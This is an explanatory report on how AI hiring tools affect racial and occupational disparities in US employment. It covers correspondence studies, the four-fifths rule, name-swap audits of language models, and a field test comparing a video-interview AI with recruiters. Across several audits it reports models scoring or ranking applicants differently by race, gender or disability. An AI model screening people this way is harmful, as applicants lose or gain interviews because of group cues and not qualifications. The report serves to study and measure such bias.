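# How reliance on AI hiring recommendations affects racial and occupational disparities in employment

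## What is AI-assisted hiring, and what disparities already exist?

In AI-assisted hiring, an employer uses software to help decide which job applicants to consider, but a person makes the final choice. The software, called an AI hiring tool, scores, ranks, recommends or interviews applicants. The recommendation is the output the recruiter sees, which can be a label, a score, a rank or a list of names. Some tools only sort résumés by how closely they match a job description. Others use a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to interview applicants and write a report on each interview.

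Hiring in the United States was unequal long before AI hiring software existed. Black workers have had higher unemployment than White workers for decades, and they hold a smaller share of management jobs than of jobs overall. AI hiring software could narrow or widen these gaps, depending largely on what it recommends, how recruiters view its recommendations, and how much they rely on them. Reliance is how far a person's choice moves toward the recommendation, compared with what that person would have chosen without it.

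### One application, from advert to offer

An application for a customer service job at a large retail chain passes through several decisions. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, warn against treating them all as one "AI match score". Finding candidates, checking them against requirements, predicting whether they will reply and recommending an interview are different tasks, and each can go wrong differently.

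Hiring starts before anyone applies, when a manager decides to fill a post and sets the requirements. Software may draft the advert, and a job platform's algorithms influence which users see it. A recruiter can also search a database of profiles and write to the people at the top of the results. This stage, called sourcing, leaves few records. People who never see the advert don't apply, so they are missing from later counts of who got through.

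Once the application arrives, screening begins with a parser, a program that splits the résumé into fields such as employers, dates, degrees and skills. Simple filters may then remove applications that lack a stated requirement, for example permission to work in the country. A matching model compares the rest with the job description and gives each a score. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reports processing speeds of about one résumé per second, so 400 applications take under seven minutes. The recruiter may only have to set a cut-off score or read down the ranked list until there are enough good names. If the recruiter opens only the top 40 of those 400 applications, the ranking has in effect rejected the other 360 without anyone looking at them.

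The remaining applicants may play assessment games, take a personality test or record answers on video. Some video tools analyse facial expression and tone of voice as well as words. A recruiter consults these scores and draws up a shortlist for the person who decides, usually the hiring manager, who interviews a few people and picks one. The manager can overrule the ranking of people on the shortlist, but can't pick someone the software removed earlier unless somebody goes back through the rejected applications.

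A person can make the final decision in a hiring process even when software makes most of the rejections. Zhao and Wei's scheme for classifying recruitment systems has separate categories for systems where a person decides at the end and systems that automate an intermediate decision. None of the 40 works they coded establishes that software can safely make the final employment decision alone. Human oversight means that a person can review and change the tool's output before it takes effect, so it has to be considered at every stage. Some laws now require human oversight.

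Employers often use several AI hiring tools together. Sharma and Molamohammadi put the number of commercial AI products for human resources at over 250, and one employer may buy its résumé parser, ranking model and video assessment from different companies. A parser that shows no bias when tested alone can still contribute to discrimination when an employer combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off. For example, a parser might often misread the dates on résumés with gaps between jobs, which would do little harm unless the ranking model rewarded unbroken employment.

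### How many employers use these tools

It is unclear what share of employers use software to score applicants, and most available figures measure something else. The trade publication HR Dive reported two such figures in late 2025. Employ Inc., which sells recruiting software, found that 65% of recruiters used AI in their work. Resume.org, a website for job seekers, found that a third of US workers believed AI would run their employer's hiring process entirely by 2026. Neither figure comes from an official or academic survey.

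Estimates of AI adoption in hiring can differ greatly depending on whether a survey counts recruiters or firms. Suppose that only the five largest of a hundred firms use AI, and that they employ 65% of all recruiters. Adoption would then be 65% by recruiter and 5% by firm.

The figures also depend on how the survey questions are worded. A recruiter who asks a chatbot to polish a job advert is "using AI", but that doesn't directly affect who gets an interview. The Resume.org figure is based on what workers believed about their employers' plans, and most workers can't see how the hiring system works. Samples can also be skewed, because a vendor that surveys its own customers and contacts will reach people who already buy recruiting software. Both surveys date from 2025, and language models have improved a good deal since.

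Public disclosures don't show how many employers use AI hiring tools. New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, but Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research in which only 5% of employers had posted the required reports. The rest may not use these tools or may not be complying with the law, and their websites don't show which.

The most useful number for understanding racial disparities would be the share of applications that pass through an AI hiring tool. It is probably well above the share of firms that use one, because large employers receive many applications and have the most reason to automate. The 65% figure is decent evidence that recruiters now commonly use some kind of AI, but weak evidence about how often AI affects who gets a job.

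### The gaps in employment

US statisticians count people as unemployed if they have no job, are available for work and have actively looked in the past four weeks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports that unemployment in November 2026 was 4.0% overall, 3.5% for White people, 3.5% for Asian people, 4.5% for Hispanic people (who may be of any race) and 6.4% for Black people. The Black rate was 1.8 times the White rate, down from 2.1 times a year earlier, when the Black rate was 8.2% and the White rate was 3.9%.

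One year's fall is weak evidence of a trend because the figures come from a sample of about 60,000 households, and the rate for a smaller group varies widely from month to month. The October edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) shows the Black unemployment rate rising from 6.0% in August to 7.0% in September, then falling to 6.6% in October. The gap between Black and White workers has been much more consistent in its existence than in its size. In February 2006, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, unemployment was 9.5% for Black workers and 4.1% for White workers. AI hiring tools did not create this gap, though they may affect it now.

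Employed people also work in different occupations. The shares below are for the third quarter of 2026 and are calculated from counts in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status*.

| Occupational group | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employed people | 73.1% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Management | 77.6% | 9.1% | 8.0% |
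| Computer and mathematical | 60.5% | 8.4% | 26.4% |
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 68.9% | 13.8% | 12.7% |
| Food preparation and serving | 69.8% | 13.6% | 6.9% |
| Transport and material moving | 65.1% | 22.2% | 5.5% |
| Healthcare support | 58.1% | 24.8% | 9.6% |

Managers earned $145,260 on average in May 2025, against $69,770 for all occupations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Home health and personal care aides, who make up much of the healthcare support group and are the largest occupation in the country, earned less than $47,000. Black workers hold about one in eight jobs overall, but one in eleven in management and one in four in healthcare support.

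Black workers' share of jobs does not fall steadily as pay rises. It is only slightly above average in food service, which pays some of the lowest wages in the economy ($32,150 for fast food and counter workers), and also among healthcare practitioners, who average $108,700. But broad categories hide a lot of sorting, such as the healthcare practitioner group, which includes both surgeons and dietetic technicians. The most extreme case is transport, where Black workers were 32.2% of transit and intercity bus drivers and 1.6% of aircraft pilots and flight engineers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

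None of these numbers isolates discrimination by employers. Schooling, age, location, wealth, personal contacts and past discrimination all feed into them.

### What happens when only the name changes

Correspondence studies measure employers' contribution to disparities more directly. Researchers send employers matched fictitious applications that differ only in a signal such as the applicant's name, then count callbacks (interview invitations and other positive replies). Because they assign the names at random, a difference in callbacks can't come from a difference in qualifications.

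The best-known example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to newspaper adverts in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service. Résumés with distinctively White names received callbacks 9.7% of the time and those with distinctively Black names 6.5%, a ratio of 0.67. The gap was similar across the occupations tested. A stronger résumé helped applicants with White names considerably more than those with Black names.

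For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs to 108 of the largest US firms. Employers contacted roughly 25% of the applicants with White names and 23% of those with Black names, a ratio of about 0.92. The gap varied widely between firms, and the fifth with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

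*The State of Hiring Discrimination* (Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, 2023) pooled 169 correspondence experiments and found a callback ratio of 0.68 for Black applicants, or 32% fewer positive responses. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) uses a gap of the same size as its human benchmark when comparing employers with language models. It also notes that decades of such experiments show no noticeable improvement.

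Whether an AI tool appears to reduce disparities depends on the baseline. A tool that produced a ratio of 0.85 would be better than the pooled estimate of 0.68 but worse than the large-firm estimate of 0.92. Part of the gap between these estimates must come from the employers studied. Kline and colleagues tested only very large companies, which tend to have formal procedures and legal departments, while the pooled experiments cover many kinds of employer in several countries. For a big US corporation considering a screening tool, 0.92 is probably the better estimate of the disparity in its current hiring, but it may understate the disparity at smaller employers.

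Kline and colleagues applied through the firms' own online systems between 2019 and 2021, and some of those systems may already have filtered or ranked applications. Their figure therefore reflects the combined effect of human judgement and any software the firms used.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Auditors and courts use a different measure because the real applicants they look at are not matched. A selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who pass a given stage of hiring, and an impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. US federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a standard known as the four-fifths rule. Small samples can produce a low ratio by chance, so careful auditors also test for statistical significance. In the strict sense, adverse impact requires both a ratio below 0.8 and statistical significance.

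Suppose 400 White and 100 Black people apply for the customer service jobs, and 120 White and 21 Black applicants pass the screening stage.

- White selection rate: 120 / 400 = 30%
- Black selection rate: 21 / 100 = 21%
- Impact ratio: 21 / 30 = 0.70

The ratio of 0.70 fails the four-fifths rule, but a standard test for the difference between two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.07. That is above the usual 0.05 threshold, so this is not adverse impact in the strict sense. If every count were four times as large, with 1,600 and 400 applicants, the ratio would be the same but the p-value would fall below 0.001, so the same selection rates would count as adverse impact at a larger employer.

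Whether an employer passes can also depend on which stage of hiring is measured. If the employer goes on to hire 24 of the 120 White applicants and 5 of the 21 Black applicants, the selection rates from application to hire are 6% and 5%. The impact ratio is then 0.83, which passes. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that regulations leave it unclear whether the rule applies at screening, at interview or at the final hire.

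The rule is also a crude test for discrimination. The average ratio that Kline and colleagues found among large firms, 0.92, is well above 0.8, even though their experiment leaves little doubt that the names caused the gap. A ratio below 0.8 among real applicants may reflect differences in job-relevant experience, and US law gives employers the chance to show this.

### A biased score, a gap in callbacks and a gap in employment

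News reports on AI hiring often slide from one of these to another, so it helps to see how they can come apart.

A hiring tool's scores are biased when two equally qualified people get different scores because of race, or because of something that stands in for race, such as a name or an address. This fault in the tool's output may not change the recruiter's decision. If the two applicants score 85 and 80 and the recruiter invites everyone above 60, both get an invitation. But the five-point gap determines who gets one if the cut-off is 82, or if the recruiter reads only the top of a long list.

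A callback gap is a difference in applicants' outcomes, and it can appear even when the AI's scores are unbiased. Recruiters may favor White candidates even when the ranking is fair, or the groups may differ in experience. Correspondence studies rule out differences in experience by design, but audits of real applicants have to account for them in another way.

An employment gap is a difference in who has work and in which jobs. Callback rates contribute to it, but applicants can partly make up for a low rate by applying to more jobs. At the rates Bertrand and Mullainathan found, an applicant with a White name needed about 10 applications for each callback, and one with a Black name needed about 15. Sending the extra applications takes time and probably means losing weeks of wages, but both applicants may still end up with a job.

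A rough calculation suggests that the racial gap in callbacks accounts for only part of the gap in unemployment. In a stable labour market, the ratio of unemployed to employed people equals the rate at which workers lose jobs divided by the rate at which unemployed people find them. The White unemployment rate is 3.5%. If the job-loss rate stayed the same and the job-finding rate fell to 68% of its level, as if every lost callback were a lost job, unemployment would rise to about 5.1%. With the large-firm ratio of 0.92, it would rise only to 3.8%. The actual Black rate is 6.4%. The calculation ignores people who give up looking and assumes that job seekers don't respond by sending more applications. Even so, a hiring tool that completely removed a callback gap of the size found in the experiments would leave part of the unemployment gap in place.

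## Do language models favour some racial groups when they screen résumés?

Many do, but which group they favour depends on the model and on how it screens. In the best-known test, from 2024, three models mostly ranked résumés with White-associated names above identical résumés with Black-associated names. Audits of newer chatbot models have mostly found either no racial gap or a small preference for Black candidates. Most of these gaps are smaller than those correspondence studies find among human employers.

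### Two ways to screen a résumé

One method ranks résumés by how similar they are to the job description. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The software computes a vector *j* for the job description and a vector *r* for each résumé, then works out their cosine similarity:

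cos(*j*, *r*) = (*j* · *r*) / (|*j*| |*r*|)

The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The recruiter sees the résumés with the highest similarity. An applicant's name is part of the résumé's text, so changing it shifts the résumé's vector slightly. If many applicants have nearly the same similarity, a slight shift can change which résumés the recruiter sees.

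The other method is to ask a chatbot-type model. The prompt contains the job description, one or more résumés and an instruction, such as to give a score from 0 to 100, answer yes or no, or pick the better of two candidates. Developers train these models in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text using a huge collection of writing. In alignment training, it then learns from curated examples to follow instructions and conform to human norms.

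Researchers audit both methods using the logic of correspondence studies. They give the model copies of a résumé that differ only in a signal of race and compare the results. The signal is usually a name, but it can also be a stated race or membership of a society for Black engineers.

### The 2024 test of embedding models

Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). According to their later summary, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), they put 80 first names on 554 résumés and compared these with 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. For each job description, they took the most similar 10% of résumés and checked whether some groups' names appeared significantly more often than others.

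In Wilson and Caliskan's tests, language models favoured White-associated names 85.1% of the time and Black-associated names 8.6% of the time, with no significant difference in the remaining 6.3%. In every test that compared Black men's names with White men's names, the models favoured the White men's names.

The 85.1% figure is a share of tests, not of applicants. Suppose a model selected 10.5% of the résumés with White names and 9.5% of those with Black names in every occupation. With enough résumés for this difference to be statistically significant, 100% of the tests would favour White names, although the impact ratio would be 0.90. The 85.1% figure therefore shows that the preference was consistent, but not how many Black applicants would have missed out.

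Some of the preference may also have come from how common the names were. To reflect the US population, Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large body of text as the Black men's names, and they found that a name's frequency affected selection. Marking down rare names is a different fault from marking down Black names, even though an applicant with a rare name loses out either way. The nine occupations were all white-collar, from chief executive to schoolteacher, so the results don't cover most low-paid work.

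These three models belong to an earlier generation, so their scores are weak evidence about embedding models in use now. Names can still affect this kind of ranking, though. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) gave every candidate in a pool the same name, then replaced it throughout with another. The top candidate changed in 17% of pools of 10 and 45.5% of pools of 50. The swap couldn't favour any group, because everyone shared the name, but it shouldn't have changed a ranking of qualifications at all.

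### Models that give a score or an answer

Chatbot-type models have produced a different pattern. In an experiment summarised in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), An, Huang, Lin and Tai had five models score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3-70b. Compared with equally qualified White men, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black men 0.30 points lower, White women 0.22 points higher and Black women 0.38 points higher. All five models favoured women, and most marked down Black men.

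A score difference of a third of a point changes the outcome only for applicants near a cut-off. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass, and the bias would lower a Black man's chance of advancing by 1.4 percentage points and raise a Black woman's by 1.7. With equal numbers of men and women, Black candidates would average only 0.07 points below White candidates, so an audit that compared applicants by race alone would have found almost no gap, even though Black men were at a disadvantage.

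Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also found that models slightly favoured women, but found that they slightly favoured non-White candidates too. They suspected that alignment training was responsible but had no direct evidence.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is the broadest comparison of models by release date, covering fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates for real entry-level vacancies and had to answer yes or no on whether to offer a phone screen. The candidates in each pair differed only in whether they had a distinctively White or Black name.

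GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, said yes to White names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by between 0.61 and 3.01 points. Two more leaned the same way, but their gaps don't survive a correction for testing fourteen models, and the other four showed no significant gap. The panel includes four models released in 2026:

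- Qwen3.5-397B: 1.04 points in favour of Black names
- GPT-5.4-mini: no significant gap
- Gemma-4-31B: 0.67 points in favour of Black names
- GLM-5.1: 1.60 points in favour of Black names

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between model generations. There is strong evidence that recent models rarely favour White names in this task, but the evidence that older models favoured them is much weaker because it comes from a single model.

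### What alignment training changes

Wang and colleagues tested the role of alignment training by comparing models before and after it. Their audit covered 20 aligned models and nine models with only pre-training, across 177 occupations. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates with different qualifications, and every résumé explicitly stated the candidate's race, gender and disability status. They then estimated how much each characteristic and qualification affected the choice.

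On average, the aligned models gave Black candidates a 9% advantage over White candidates with the same qualifications. Given two otherwise identical candidates, they would choose the Black candidate about 52 times out of 100. All but two of the aligned models favoured Black candidates. Women had a 13% advantage over men, while candidates who reported a disability had a 6% disadvantage.

Ten of the aligned models had a matching version without alignment training. In these pairs, alignment raised the Black advantage from about 2% to about 10%, which Wang and colleagues report as an amplification of 413%. However, the unaligned versions hardly responded to anything on the résumé, and alignment also multiplied the weight of every qualification by three to five. According to the published coefficients, being Black had the same effect as an extra 0.20 years of work experience before alignment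 and 0.24 years after it. The weight of race relative to grades rose more, by about half.

So most of the amplification came from models responding more strongly to every kind of information, and a smaller part came from their giving race more weight relative to qualifications. Alignment would still widen the gap between equally qualified applicants of different races.

The content of the training data may explain why alignment helped Black candidates but not disabled candidates. Wang and colleagues examined the safety-related part of the alignment data for Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish their training data. Conversations advocating equal standing for disabled people were 40% rarer than those advocating it for racial groups. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by retraining a model on different data.

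The Black advantage was slightly larger in better-paid occupations, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). If the difference is real, it would counteract the shortage of Black workers in management.

### How the gaps compare with human recruiters

The table gives each result as the selection rate of Black candidates divided by that of comparable White candidates. The ratios for An and colleagues and for Gao and colleagues are calculated from their published rates.

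| Source | Who or what screened | Black–White ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Lippens and colleagues | Human employers, pooled experiments | 0.68 |
| Kline and colleagues | Human employers, large US firms | 0.92 |
| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo with a cut-off of 80, men only | 0.96 |
| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo with a cut-off of 80, women only | 1.01 |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, yes or no | 0.98 |
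| Gao and colleagues | Thirteen later models, yes or no | 1.00 to 1.07 |
| Wang and colleagues | Aligned models, choice between two | 1.09 |

Every model in the table comes closer to equal treatment than the pooled human estimate. The improvement over the large-firm estimate is less certain, since ratios of 1.09 and 0.92 are about equally far from equality, in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues' ratio also comes from forced choices between two candidates, while employers in correspondence studies can call back both or neither.

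The comparison between language models and human employers can change with how the racial gap is measured. Gao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap of 2.12 percentage points exceeds the 1.6-point gap that Kline and colleagues found within employers. But GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 91% of candidates, while the human employers called back about a quarter, so the model's gap is much smaller as a ratio. It looks worse if one counts rejections, because the model rejected about 10% of candidates with Black names and 8% of those with White names.

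### Why the audits disagree

The age of the model explains only part of the disagreement, because audits of the same model also conflict. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored women higher than men, while Gao and colleagues found that its rate of yes answers was 1.92 percentage points higher for men. The teams gave the model different tasks and may also have used different versions of it.

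In *FAIRE*, Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025) asked five models both to score résumés one at a time and to rank them in groups of five. GPT-4o-mini's average scores for the racial groups differed by no more than 0.05 points. When it ranked candidates from first to fifth, Black candidates had an average position of 1.7, White candidates 3.2 and Native American candidates 4.3. The ranked candidates had different underlying résumés, so qualifications could explain some of the spread. Still, an employer who checked only the scores would have seen almost no racial difference and might then have used the model to rank candidates.

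The wording of the job advert can matter even more. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested six small models that anyone can download and run. They wrote 20 pairs of adverts, in which one advert used inclusive language, such as a welcome to candidates from underrepresented backgrounds, and the other used phrases like "seamless cultural fit". The models rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend the job to a candidate.

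| Stated race | Inclusive advert | "Cultural fit" advert | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |

When adverts stressed "cultural fit", Black candidates still scored slightly above White candidates on average, so their advantage shrank but did not reverse, although Kitahara and Yamaguchi call the larger falls in non-White candidates' scores a penalty. Mistral was the exception, rating non-White candidates 1.27 points below White candidates with these adverts.

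These effects are far larger than the ones from name swaps, and the design probably exaggerates them. The candidate profile gave a race but no skills, education or experience, so the models had almost nothing else to base a recommendation on. The task was also to recommend a job to a person, which is closer to what a job platform does than to screening applicants. The study is good evidence that an advert's wording can change how a model treats race, but not a reliable measure of how much this happens with full résumés.

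However, adding realistic detail to the prompt doesn't necessarily shrink the gap. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Karvonen and Marks found that simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. In Gao and colleagues' audit, which gave the models only a few facts about each vacancy, the largest gaps were 3.01 points for race and 5.80 points for gender.

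Audits also differ in how they signal race, and names carry other information too. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests models that act on applications, warns that Hispanic names can also suggest that someone was born abroad. Stating race outright avoids this problem, but few real résumés do it.

Keita and colleagues created versions of 2,484 résumés using a combination of cues, including names, pronouns, memberships and descriptive phrases. They asked five models, most of them older, to estimate a salary for each version. Racial differences varied widely by model. With the models in the role of an ordinary recruiter, 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups were significant for GPT-3.5 and none were for Llama. Asian versions tended to get the highest estimates, and White and Native American versions the lowest. In a separate check, however, the models classified only 8% of the White versions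 as White, so this ranking may partly reflect how clearly a résumé signals any minority group.

An audit's result can depend heavily on which cues it changes. GPT-4o-mini had estimated higher salaries for men, and a follow-up test separated the cues for gender, though not for race. Changing only the name, title and pronouns made no detectable difference, so an audit that swapped only names would have missed the gap. The gap appeared when the researchers switched from stereotypically female descriptions, such as "understanding", to stereotypically male ones, such as "technical".

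Deleting names wouldn't remove every cue to a candidate's background. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) added subtle social and cultural markers to anonymised résumés and tested 18 models. Agreement between the models on which of eight groups they favoured was moderate to strong.

Some of the disagreement is probably noise. A model can give different answers to the same request, and a study that compares many groups, models and tasks will find some significant gaps by chance. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) fixed 36 comparisons in advance across hiring, lending and medical triage, and none was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Its hiring test was precise enough to rule out an average penalty of more than about 0.05 places in a ranking. In *AgentFairBench*, 4 of 34 results remained significant after correction. The small gaps published for any single model therefore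 deserve some suspicion, but chance can't easily explain why nearly all the later models in Gao and colleagues' much larger audit showed gaps in the same direction.

### From a bare model to a hiring product

Almost all of these audits test a model with a prompt that the researchers wrote. An employer buys a product with its own prompt, parser and cut-off, and perhaps with extra training. Since the task and the wording can both change the result, an audit of the underlying model doesn't show whether the product favours some racial groups.

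A name-swap audit also can't detect disparities that come from the qualifications a tool selects for. Suppose a tool passes only applicants with no gaps in employment, and 50% of White applicants and 40% of Black applicants meet that requirement. Black applicants then pass at 0.80 times the rate of White applicants (the impact ratio), but swapping names changes nothing because the tool doesn't use them. An employer would need data on its real applicants to find this gap, and evidence on job performance to judge whether the requirement is worth having.

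Some tools may look fair because they assess candidates poorly. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, audited eight widely used AI platforms, first for bias and then for competence. Several that seemed relatively unbiased couldn't distinguish relevant experience from irrelevant experience. A tool that gives everyone roughly the same score, or chooses at random, will pass a name-swap test.

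Recruiters may see written summaries of résumés as well as scores. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries with different names attached. The facts stayed largely stable, but the evaluative language varied a little with the name, mostly in the most extreme summaries. When another model made hiring decisions from these summaries, its decisions were unstable in both directions, with no group steadily disadvantaged. An audit that compares group averages could miss this, even if individual applicants gained or lost an interview because of their name.

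Independent researchers have less evidence on purpose-built hiring products because vendors rarely give them access. Webster cites a comparison by Anzenberg and colleagues in which a proprietary hiring model was more accurate and more equitable than several general-purpose language models, which showed significant disparities. This shows that results for general-purpose models may not apply to specialised products, though one comparison can't establish that specialised products are fairer in general.

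## Can AI assessment be fairer than human recruiters?

AI assessment can produce more racially mixed shortlists than recruiters do. In the best test so far, a commercial tool did this while predicting applicants' later careers at least as well as recruiters did. But it ranked Black and Hispanic applicants above White and Asian applicants, and the evidence can't yet show whether that ranking was accurate.

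### The same interviews, scored twice

Vendors rarely let outsiders test their AI hiring tools against human recruiters, which makes one recent experiment especially useful. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised real vacancies for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They invited most applicants to an asynchronous interview, in which applicants record answers to set questions without an interviewer. A commercial AI tool and four professional recruiters then independently scored the same 1,019 interviews using the same criteria.

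The tool transcribes each answer, and a language model turns the transcript into a list of numbers. A regression (a formula that gives each number a weight) then converts the list into scores for skills such as communication and adaptability. The vendor fitted the formula to more than 125,000 interview ratings by human experts. The tool doesn't receive the applicant's résumé, face or stated race.

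Avery and colleagues compared White and Asian applicants with underrepresented minorities, who were nearly all Black or Hispanic and made up 32% of those interviewed. The scores below are in standard deviations from the average, so that the AI's scores can be compared with the recruiters'.

| Applicants | AI score | Recruiters' score |
|---|---|---|
| Underrepresented minorities | +0.12 | −0.09 |
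| White and Asian | −0.06 | +0.06 |

Minority applicants scored 0.208 standard deviations higher with the AI than with the recruiters, enough to move a candidate from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Adjusting for applicants' backgrounds barely changed the racial gap in either set of scores.

The difference carried over to the shortlists. Minority applicants made up 37.4% of the AI's top quarter and 30.3% of the recruiters' top quarter, so an AI shortlist of 100 people would include about seven more minority applicants. They made up 28.9% of the top quarter from a separate tool that scored only résumés.

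The top quarter gives a fairer comparison than the top 10%, where the shares were 42.0% and 30.0%. The wider gap in the top 10% is misleading because the recruiters gave so many tied scores that the same cut-off marks both their top 10% and their top quarter. Their "top 10%" therefore contains about 25% of the applicants.

In Avery and colleagues' experiment, the AI also read only interview transcripts, while the recruiters watched or listened to the recordings and could respond to an applicant's accent, voice or appearance. If accent or appearance caused the racial gap in the recruiters' scores, an employer might remove some of it by giving recruiters transcripts, without using AI scores, though the experiment didn't test this.

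Recruiters were less consistent than the AI in other ways. Their scores for later answers had correlations above 0.80 with their score for the first answer, compared with about 0.5 for the AI. Their average scores also changed over the working day. These patterns make human scores noisier for all applicants, but they don't explain why the recruiters placed minority applicants lower.

### How well the scores predicted careers

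A more diverse shortlist is easier to defend if the scores behind it predict later success at work (predictive validity). Avery and colleagues looked up the applicants on LinkedIn about a year later and found roughly 80% of them. The table shows the percentage-point change in the probability of each outcome when an applicant's score was one standard deviation higher.

| Outcome a year later | AI score | Recruiters' score |
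|---|---|---|
| New job or role | +7.2 | +3.9 |
| In work, if unemployed when applying | +7.9 | +1.2 |
| Senior job title | +6.1 | −1.2 |

The AI's scores were nearly twice as predictive as the human scores for new jobs, and the difference was larger for moving into work and for seniority. However, when Avery and colleagues tested the difference directly, the AI's lead was significant only at the 10% level for new jobs and for moving into work. The lead was clearer for seniority, but the researchers hadn't included that outcome in their advance plan, and some applicants may have held their senior titles before the interview. If so, the AI was partly identifying people who were already experienced, which is useful, rather than predicting who would become senior.

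Both the AI score and the recruiters' score only weakly predicted who found a new job. The AI score explained 2% of the variation, a correlation of about 0.14, compared with a correlation of about 0.08 for the recruiters. This is good evidence that the AI predicted no worse than these recruiters, but weaker evidence that it predicted better.

The outcomes also depend on other employers' decisions. If those employers discriminate, a talented Black applicant may get a high score and still fail to find a job. That would make an AI that rates Black applicants highly look less accurate than it is, and make recruiters who share the employers' bias look more accurate. The AI's true lead could therefore be larger than the table shows.

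Another possibility is that the results make the AI look better than it is. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the interview platform at the time, so some applicants may have faced the same tool when they applied elsewhere. A high score would then predict a new job partly because the tool helped decide who got one. Avery and colleagues could not separate this effect from real skill. Their outcomes also measure whether applicants got jobs, and someone who is good at getting jobs may not be as good at doing them.

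### Accuracy or overcorrection?

The AI reversed the recruiters' racial gap, scoring minority applicants 0.19 standard deviations above White and Asian applicants. Minority applicants may have given better answers that the recruiters failed to recognize, or the vendor's efforts to remove bias may have gone too far.

Avery and colleagues don't name the vendor, but their description closely matches Hirevue, a large seller of video interview software. Hirevue's *AI Explainability Statement Summary* (2022) gives the same figure of more than 125,000 expert ratings, and its *AI Readiness Guide* describes a tool that reads transcripts with the same kind of language model. Hirevue explains in *Artificial Intelligence + Hiring* that it penalises its algorithm for significant differences between demographic groups.

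Rottman, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data*, who worked at Hirevue, set out how such a penalty works. The dilemma is that the hiring tests with the highest predictive validity also tend to have the most adverse impact. Ordinary training chooses the weights that make prediction errors as small as possible. The penalised version adds a second term, which in simplified form gives:

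quantity to minimise = prediction error + λ × difference between groups' scores

When the penalty λ is zero, the model copies any racial gap in the ratings it learned from. Similarly, if managers have given women lower ratings, the model may learn to mark down the phrase "my husband" because it reveals that the speaker is probably a woman. As λ rises, the model puts less weight on words that separate the groups.

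The finished formula is the same for every applicant. This matters because Rottman and colleagues warn that US employers can't legally use methods that adjust a person's score according to their group. When the researchers tested the penalty on video interviews, it reduced group differences while keeping predictive validity.

A penalty like this is meant to eliminate differences between groups, so it doesn't fully explain why minority applicants did better. But the vendor would have set the weights using people who applied for many kinds of job, and a formula that balances the groups in one pool can favour either group in another. The technology applicants who finished these interviews may have differed in makeup from the pool the vendor used.

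The career data allow a rough check of whether the AI overrated minority applicants. If it did, they should have done worse afterwards than White and Asian applicants with the same score. Avery and colleagues' published estimates imply that, at an average AI score, about 42% of minority applicants and 45% of White and Asian applicants found a new job or role. The difference is small enough to be chance, and employer discrimination could produce it even if the scores were accurate.

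The same check applies to the recruiters. If they had underrated minority applicants, those applicants should have done better than others with the same human score. Instead they did about 2 percentage points worse, a difference that could also be due to chance. So the career data don't show that the AI was too generous or that the recruiters were too harsh, but a sample of about 800 people is too small to rule out either.

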